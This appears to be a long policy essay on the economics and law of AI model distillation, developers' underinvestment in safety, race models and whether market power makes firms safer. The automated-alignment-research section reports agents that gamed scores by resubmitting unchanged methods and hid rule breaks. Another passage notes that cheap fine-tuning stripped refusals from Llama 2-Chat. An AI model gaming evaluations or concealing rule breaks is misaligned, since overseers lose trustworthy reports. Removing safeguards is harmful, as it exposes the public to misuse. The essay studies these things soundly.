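Taking closed weights from a developer's servers is already illegal. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and stealing it can be a federal crime in the United States. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. However, American law expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made. A developer that publishes its weights gives up their secrecy.

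Outputs are harder to protect, because the developer sells them to anyone with an account. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) suggests that *Compulife v. Newman* might help developers. In that case, a company used an automated program to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a competitor's public website. A federal appeals court held that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that collecting so many by machine could be improper. A distiller with a paid account has a better defence than that company had, because the developer has expressly permitted it to send requests.

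Copyright gives developers little protection for outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Text that a model writes by itself therefore has no copyright in the United States. Copyright in weights is also doubtful, because people choose the data and the training method but an algorithm sets the numbers. Developers hold copyright in the software their engineers write, but a student model can learn from outputs without copying that software.

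Patents are the only one of these rights that can stop a competitor that reaches the same invention independently. A developer can patent a new training technique for 20 years from the date it applies, but it can't patent a list of weights or a body of text. Judges also treat mathematics as an abstract idea that nobody can patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an American appeals court rejected patents on established machine-learning methods applied to a new kind of data. An applicant must also publish the technique, and would then struggle to prove that a competitor had used it in a private data centre. An American patent doesn't cover training done in China.

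The European Union has a separate database right, which lasts 15 years and covers collections that took substantial investment to gather, check or present. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that money spent on creating the data doesn't count towards that investment. A model creates its outputs, so a collection of them would probably fail this test. Weights would probably not qualify either, because the items in a database must be meaningful on their own, and a single weight isn't. The right is also limited to European makers, which excludes American developers unless a European company made the database.

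Contracts are the most direct protection for a model's outputs. The leading developers forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and can close the account of a customer who does so or sue for breach. But, as Tiwari notes, the terms bind only those who agreed to them. A company that buys outputs from a middleman may not have broken any contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids unauthorised access, so it is hard to apply to a paying customer. A claim under the Act is stronger against someone who opened accounts under false names.

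Published weights also come with contract terms, but these often permit what closed developers forbid. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, expressly allows distillation. Fine-tuning published weights within the terms of their licence is lawful, and so is catching up independently, unless doing so infringes a patent. Existing law therefore protects developers well against theft but only partly against distillation. Tiwari proposes closing this gap with a statute against systematic, large-scale extraction that aims to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, benchmarking and interoperability testing. A new exclusive right over models would restrict much more than this statute.

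### H.R. 8283 and executive action

House Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April. According to its official title, the bill targets foreign adversaries that extract "key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models". As introduced, it would require the Secretary of State to identify and publicly name foreign companies that conduct "model extraction attacks". Officials would then decide whether to add those companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies, and the president could freeze their American assets.

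The bill would define an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the extractor gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaches terms that forbid such training. Developers write those terms, so they would partly decide what counts as an attack. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics want Congress to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks existing law is probably too weak against state-affiliated extraction, but also wants changes to protect legitimate research.

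The bill would apply to any foreign company that conducted such an attack, including one from France or Japan, but not to an American developer that distilled a competitor's model. It would not give developers a new right to sue or require them to put the money they saved toward safety.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, but neither chamber had passed it by November. The Senate's BLADE Act, also aimed at foreign distillers, was still in committee then. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act of 22 October, would have the government's standards agency write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST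 With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The executive branch can act without waiting for Congress. The day after the committee's vote, Kratsios signed NSTM-4, a memorandum that treats foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government can already add companies to the Entity List or impose sanctions under emergency economic powers. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider both against foreign companies that stole intellectual property.

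The September advisory imposed no penalties. The agencies advised developers to detect distillation campaigns, share information about them, and subtly alter the outputs they send to suspected distillers without disclosing the change. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

### The developers' own training data

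Frontier developers trained their models on books, websites and code that other people wrote, mostly without asking or paying them. Critics therefore see a double standard when the same companies call it theft to train on their models' outputs. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the result was so different from the books. The judge also held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

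The authors in that case held copyrights and still couldn't stop the training. Developers hold no copyright in their models' outputs, so in this respect they want more protection from competitors than authors have from developers. Developers can reply that a distilled model competes directly with the original, while a chatbot rarely replaces a particular novel. They can add that the accused companies lied about who they were and broke terms they had accepted. The second reply is more awkward for Anthropic, which Reddit sued in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' posts in breach of the site's terms.

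The objection is stronger as a point about fairness than about economics. If copying prevents developers from recovering the cost of a model, it does so however they obtained their data. But a rule against training on other people's work without permission, if applied evenly, would raise costs for frontier developers as well as for the companies that copy them.

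## Safety work as an investment

Cheap copying limits what a developer can earn from a model. Even without copying, developers might spend too little on safety work, because many of the people it protects never pay for it. The share of the benefit that the developer captures depends on the kind of safety work.

### Who gains from safety work

Customers pay for reliability and for safeguards against everyday failures. A bank wants its assistant to refuse to give legal advice and to ignore instructions hidden in an email, so a developer whose model does both reliably can charge more or win more customers. A developer also recovers much of what it spends on securing its model weights, because a thief could sell the same model. This security also protects outsiders, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

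Alignment research is meant to make models pursue the goals people intend, and evaluation research measures what models can do and how they tend to behave. The company that pays for this work gets a safer model and perhaps a better reputation, but its rivals can use whatever it publishes.

A developer that delays a model for safety loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders. In April 2026 Anthropic initially limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of what the model could do, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. It also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends about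 $740 million on research every two weeks. The pause probably cost much less, because the chips could do other work and because, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, it covered only some of the company's training.

| Safety work | Who gains | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and customer safeguards | Customers | Higher prices or more sales |
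| Security of its own weights | The developer, and people a thief could harm | Continued control of its product |
| Published alignment and evaluation research | Every developer and the public | A safer model, some reputation |
| Delay | The public, and rivals that pick up sales | Very little |

Some work belongs in more than one row. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human preferences, partly as safety research. Other developers adopted it at little expense, and it later helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and point out that sharing a safety advance can also spread a dangerous capability.

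Blomquist and colleagues treat safety as a public good, meaning that one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others (it is non-rival) and nobody can be kept from benefiting (it is non-excludable). They warn that each company may rely on the others' spending, leaving too little in total. A safety method that a developer keeps secret is closer to a club good, which is non-rival but excludable, like a satellite network. The economist Mancur Olson noted that someone who gains enough from a public good may pay for some of it alone, so a large developer might fund some alignment research itself.

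### The underinvestment calculation

A simple model shows how much such a developer would pay. Suppose that spending s on safety research produces a total benefit of

2k√s,

where k measures how productive the research is. The square root means that spending four times as much only doubles the benefit. An extra dollar then brings k/√s of benefit, so for society as a whole it is worth spending until k/√s falls to 1, which happens at s = k². A developer that receives only a share x of the benefit stops earlier, when xk/√s falls to 1, and spends

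s = (xk)².

Its spending is therefore x² of the social optimum. With a share of 30%, it spends 9% of the optimum.

To see what a monopolist would change, suppose the optimum is $10 billion and the developer receives 30% of the benefit, its rivals 20% and third parties 50%.

| Who decides | Share of benefit received | Spending | Benefit to everyone | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer among several | 30% | $0.9 billion | $6 billion | $5.1 billion |
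| A monopolist | 50% | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Society as a whole | 100% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

When the developer stops at $0.9 billion, another dollar would produce $3.33 of benefit. The developer would get $1 of that, its rivals 67 cents and third parties $1.67. The rivals won't spend the dollar either, because it would bring them less than it costs. A monopolist that had absorbed the rivals would count their benefit as its own and raise spending to 25% of the optimum. It would stop there because it would have no financial reason to count third parties' benefit.

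The developers could reach the same $2.5 billion without merging by paying for research jointly. A legal right to stop rivals from using a safety method is a worse substitute because, unless the owner sells licences, the rivals' 20% of the benefit disappears and their customers use less safe models.

The 9% figure assumes that the benefit grows with the square root of spending, and nobody has measured the true relationship. If each doubling of spending added the same benefit, a developer with a 30% share would spend 30% of the optimum. If the benefit grew with the three-quarters power of spending, so that returns diminished more slowly, it would spend less than 1%. Although the developer in the example spends only 9% of the optimum, its $0.9 billion produces about half of the net benefit that society could get.

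For severe harms, the developer's share is probably well below 30%. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, people depicted in fake intimate images may not be customers of the company whose model produced them. Victims can sue, but the developer may share responsibility with the company that built the application and the person who used it.

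Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one worth $2 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss. With x at 10%, it would spend 1% of the optimum on prevention. A monopolist worth twice as much would spend 4%.

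All of this assumes that developers care only about profit. Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on key matters after the company goes public, partly so that they can put its mission ahead of shareholders' interests, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Founders who value outsiders' safety for its own sake would act as if x were higher. The size of this effect depends on the founders, and competition may limit how much safety work they can afford.

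### Safety that customers pay for

Tsoy models a single AI provider with competing business customers to show how far the market will pay for everyday reliability. In one example, the customers are travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. The agencies then negotiate their fees, add their own safety training and compete for sales. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

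Competition has two opposing effects on how much the agencies invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so each invests more than the agencies would choose as a group. Suppose that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the agencies' products score 0.5 on Tsoy's measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. Five agencies would then each aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. But with five agencies in the market instead of two, each sells less and so gains less from cutting the cost of each sale. Each therefore aims for about 17% less data than it would with only one competitor.

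The provider's training helps every agency at once, so its return grows with the number of agencies, but the provider has to bargain for payment. If it charges a fixed subscription, has half of the bargaining power and supplies data whose value to the agencies rises with the square root of the amount supplied, it does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. This follows from the x² rule with x at one half, and holds as long as the agencies are also training their models. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates separately.

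In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Fines for accidents raise safety investment but reduce profits, while subsidies raise both at public expense.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the model's main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. The model therefore captures the part of the shortfall that comes from bargaining within the industry, and any harm to third parties would add to it. The main model has a single provider, so it also can't show how competition between frontier developers affects their safety work. Its results do suggest that competing businesses will demand reliable AI models, which weakens the case for protecting a developer from competition so that it can afford to supply them.

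### Increasing returns in safety research

Safety research also has increasing returns, because developers can reuse the same method. Each has to adapt it to its own models and check that it still works, but that usually costs much less than finding the method.

Incident reports, like shared tests, become more valuable as more developers contribute, and they don't favour any one developer. If ten developers each have five serious incidents a year and report them all, each can learn from 50 incidents instead of five. An eleventh developer can learn from those 50 and adds five more for the others. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. A developer would still prefer to read its competitors'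 reports without publishing its own, since publishing reveals its failures to customers and regulators.

Developers can lose part of their investment in safety after they release a model's weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on fine-tuning that removed most refusals from Llama 2-Chat, whose weights Meta had published after extensive safety training. Safeguards that an API provider runs outside the model, such as request filters and account closures, don't come with downloaded weights.

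Developers can make some of the investment last longer. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering training data prevented models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge. Someone who downloads such a model has to teach it the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing a refusal. Open weights also help safety research, because outsiders can retrain the models and study the results.

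### Automated alignment research

AI agents have begun to do some of this research cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and use it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

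A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests and rejected methods that made it significantly worse at general tasks. The researchers kept one more test hidden from the agents. On that test, models trained with the top method for each of the ten failures outscored the untrained model, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times the size. When agents had only one test to improve against, their results did not generalise.

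Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the agents' method look somewhat better than it is.

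The agents cost about $4 an hour in API charges, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips for training, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. In an earlier Anthropic project, nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap on a safety research problem for about $18,000 of compute, while two people closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

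Both projects had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already know how to measure, and left out problems such as supervising a model on work that people can't reliably judge. Even with clear scores, 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. Such cheating would be much harder to detect on a problem without a trustworthy test.

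Lower costs would increase safety research but would not close the gap. In the square-root model, halving the cost of research leads a developer to do four times as much of it and spend twice as much on it. The optimum also quadruples, so a developer with a 30% share still does 9% of what would be best. But cheap agents make it easier for universities and charities to do the research themselves, at least where small open-weight models are good enough and no developer's cooperation is necessary.

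### What developers spend

Frontier developers publish little about their spending on safety. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for it, The Indian Express reported. The company told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

Anthropic had published a partial figure earlier that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. During one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Safety included alignment, interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

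Tom's Hardware puts research computing in the first half of 2026 at a minimum of $5.93 billion, and 6% of that is about $360 million, or 2% of revenue. This is a rough estimate, since one week may not represent six months. It also omits salaries, which matter because, as Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic pointing out, safety research can take a lot of staff time and relatively little computing. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability research, which lowers the figure.

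In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's spending on research computing would have been about $2 billion in the half-year. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where extra computing for safety should come from. Gan's model starts with a developer that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Taking computing from customers makes their service worse now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point at which chips used for that research become free to serve customers.

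Gan finds that when capability research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing, expanding safety research harms customers least if the chips come from capability research. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing went to something other than serving paying customers, the same share as in Anthropic's figures for the first half of the year. If Gan is right, such a developer could expand safety research this way without extra revenue. A competitor might then overtake it, a risk that Gan's model includes only as a deadline for reaching each level of capability.

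Gan also finds that developers should do more of the safety work early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. In one scenario, this policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and in a milder one from 25% to 14%. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results are useful mainly for comparing policies.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023. It created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. According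 to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The wording made the pledge hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most in the last year. OpenAI has since described the commitment as covering AI safety in general, which would let the company count work outside the team.

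Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI promised less than it seemed to, because "secured to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power has tripled every year since, that amount would be only 0.7% of its total by July 2026.

The team's trouble came from how OpenAI divided its chips. More revenue would have bought more chips, but the same managers would have decided who got them. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company that promised safety work in return for market protection would have to specify the amount, the dates and what counts as safety work, and let someone outside the company check that it kept the promise.

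### Governments and philanthropy

Safety funding from sources other than AI developers has grown quickly from a very small base. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that people spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The donors listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025, and the bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided $400 million of the 2025 total. According to the bulletin, all the big donors except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time.

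Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes and research programmes. Donations have grown rapidly since then and may now exceed government funding again. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. They presumably expect customers to pay for the results, so this money is more likely to fund reliability and security than research anyone can use for free.

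The donations expected for 2026 equal only about ten days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but they are about two and a half times what Anthropic would spend on computing for safety work in a full year at the rate estimated above.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $250 million in 2026. Besides safety research, its programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's wealth comes from its stake in the company, so OpenAI's commercial success can fund safety work that the company's managers don't control. This arrangement depends on who owns OpenAI's shares and doesn't require legal protection from competitors.

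## Does market power make firms safer?

Protection from rivals could make a developer safer in two ways. Higher profits could pay for more researchers and tests, and with fewer rivals the developer could lose less by waiting. A firm has market power if it can keep its prices above cost without losing most of its customers. Market power usually brings higher profits, but the firm still decides whether to spend them on safety.

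### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of how rivals affect caution, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

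Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = µ ÷ en.

If µ is at least en, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. Below that point, halving the number of teams has the same effect as halving enmity.

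The table gives the probability of disaster when e is 1. When µ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest, but when µ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
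| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Knowing more about rivals tends to make the race more dangerous. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 allows full precautions. A longer lead therefore makes the leader more careful, which is the best theoretical support for protecting it.

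But the model doesn't include money, so it can't show what a team would do with higher profits. Exclusive rights for the winner would also make losing worse, which raises e and makes every team less careful during the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to the opposite policy, in which developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits.

Later models include customers who can leave a careless developer. In Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but one that skips precautions may lose all its customers if they find out. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, giving it two thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. If the only drawback of precautions is the lost speed,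 skipping them increases the developer's expected market share only when the chance of exposure is below 25%.

Protecting the leader might also make its rivals more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players in a two-player race were more reckless when they fell behind. A law that extended the leader's lead could therefore make the leader safer but the developers behind it less safe.

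### Prizes and guaranteed profits

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each spends 5% of its computing on safety and chooses how much to spend on capability research. A developer that gets ahead is more likely to win the prize, but each developer keeps some value even if it loses. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times that value.

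Gan assumes that three racing developers each put half their computing power into capability research and that this carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk covers the period from the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The other results follow from the model.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
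|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 11% | 53% |
| Three developers | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 95% | 81% |
| Three developers, prize tripled | 95% | 81% |
| Three developers, value each keeps anyway tripled | 8% | 49% |
| Three developers under a common speed rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Having fewer developers helps considerably. A single developer would go as slowly as the common rule requires, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear the whole risk to the industry's profits.

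The effect of protection depends on who receives it. In Gan's model, giving an exclusive right to whoever builds a new AI system first speeds up the race because it makes the prize larger. Protection that raised the profits of all three developers equally would slow them down, because each would have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain by winning. But it would also have to keep out newcomers, who would otherwise enter the market to share those profits.

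If developers devoted more of their computing to safety, they would also race faster, which would offset much of the benefit. If all three developers raised safety's share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. With the same share under a common speed rule, it would be about 4%.

Gan also finds that if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. This would require the opposite of exclusive rights. In practice, though, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

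These percentages depend heavily on the assumed 75%. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, so the gap is much smaller. Revenue from customers doesn't affect developers' choices in the model, so the model tests how competition affects speed but not whether a firm with higher prices would spend more on safety.

### What a firm has to lose

Economists who study banks have a more direct argument for market power. A bank's charter is its licence to operate, and its charter value is the future profit it would lose if it failed. Suppose a risky choice brings a bank an immediate gain g but adds a probability p of losing future profits worth V. The cautious choice is better for the bank if

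pV > g.

If the risky choice adds a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, the bank will turn down any gain below $1 billion. If protection doubles V, the amount the bank could lose, it will turn down any gain below $2 billion.

Michael Keeley tested whether market power makes banks safer in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), using data on large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured market power by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their book value. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters and led banks to take more risk.

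*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) recommends combining capital requirements with limits on the interest banks pay depositors. Requiring banks to hold more capital encourages caution by putting more of their owners' money at risk. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits and gives banks less to lose. Limiting deposit interest would protect those profits from competition. Even this argument for protection combines it with supervision and a requirement that owners risk their own money.

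Other economists dispute the conclusion. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò pointed out in 2005 that a bank with market power charges borrowers higher interest rates, which can push them into riskier projects and make the bank's loans less safe.

The argument applies to AI only in part, because a developer can lose its future profits by being too cautious as well as by causing a disaster. Suppose precautions remove a probability p of a ruinous accident but add a probability q of losing the market to a faster rival. Precautions then pay only if

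(p − q)V > g,

where g is now the immediate cost of the precautions. If p is 1%, q is 2% and V is $100 billion, the precautions save an expected $1 billion and cost an expected $2 billion before counting g. Doubling V makes them even less attractive. Market protection therefore encourages caution only if it reduces q enough, and a right against copying wouldn't reduce the threat from a rival that catches up independently.

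A developer may also expect to survive a disaster it causes. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies on which important parts of society depend may take more risks if they expect a government rescue, though it notes that the evidence is mixed. A rescue lowers the owners' chance of loss, but the public still suffers the harm.

### Airlines and nuclear plants

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied whether more profitable airlines have fewer accidents, using data on 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue), allowing for flight length, experience, Alaskan and international routes, and industry-wide changes over time.

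In Rose's study of airlines, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This basic estimate was imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That comparison makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers make airlines both more profitable and safer.

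The same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents among the smallest airlines in the study, but with no clear change among the largest. Rose suggests that large carriers may have had easier access to money or come under closer supervision. Higher profits also don't necessarily reflect market power, since an airline can earn more by cutting its costs. Rose's accident data showed no rise in risk after the United States ended economic regulation of airlines in 1978 and exposed them to more competition.

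As in aviation, AI customers can't easily inspect the safety work, and a company short of money might cut it first. But Anthropic and OpenAI have raised huge sums from investors, which makes them more like the large carriers. An airline also puts its own passengers, crew and aircraft at risk, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on outsiders.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that respect. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied American reactors after many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities, which had been able to recover approved costs from their customers, sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Hausman compared how safety changed at those reactors after the sales with how it changed at the reactors utilities kept. Safety did not deteriorate at the sold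 reactors, and on some measures it improved.

Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation in nuclear power were associated with a 10% increase in reactors' operating performance, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. One likely reason is that the companies that bought the reactors lost money whenever one stopped. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day, so preventing faults also protects revenue. The buyers often ran many reactors, so part of the improvement may have come from experience rather than competition.

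An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent crashes and unreliable answers. But a model can keep earning money while it has a dangerous capability or a hidden flaw, and the developer loses revenue if it pauses the model to investigate. Nuclear operators also work under a federal regulator that keeps inspectors at each plant and can order a plant to shut down. Frontier AI developers in the United States have no equivalent regulator, so Hausman's result may depend on supervision that they lack.

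### Emissions tests and hospitals

Competition can reduce safety when customers want less safety. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the people who would breathe the exhaust had no say in which facility the drivers used.

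Some AI users have also preferred a less safe product. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had a record of flattering its users, with GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Outside evaluators could face similar pressure if developers chose and paid them, since a strict evaluator might lose business to a lenient one. The comparison with New York's testers is weaker for business customers, who often want strong safeguards. New York also restricted what testers could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract drivers.

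Competition made English hospitals safer. From 2006, the government let patients choose their hospital and paid hospitals a fixed national price for each case. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared areas where patients had several hospitals nearby with areas where they had few. After the reform, a 10% lower Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, was associated with about 2.9% fewer deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. They used these deaths as an indicator of a hospital's general quality because heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital.

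An earlier English reform, which let hospitals compete on price in the 1990s, had made quality worse. Buyers of care had little information about death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage reported in 2008 that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times but higher death rates from heart attacks. They concluded that these hospitals had shortened waits, which buyers could see, by sacrificing aspects of quality that buyers couldn't see.

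AI developers compete on price, speed and test scores, as hospitals in the 1990s competed on price and waiting times. Publishing safety results might encourage developers to compete on safety too, but only on the kinds of safety that customers value. A patient benefits directly from a safer hospital, but a company that buys API access gains little when its supplier prevents a stranger from building a weapon.

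### The *International AI Safety Report*'s sources

The 2025 report's warning about high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects applies to highly competitive markets. The report claims that firms in such markets invest too little in safety, but the theory and empirical studies it cites don't establish this.

In one of them, *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) examined a similar claim, that countries weaken labour protections when close export competitors do. Their data covered most of the world's states over nearly three decades, and they found no sign that export competition had triggered a race to the bottom. Another cited work, by Gareth Porter, concerns competition and pollution standards. Both are about standards across countries, not what a firm with high fixed costs spends on safety.

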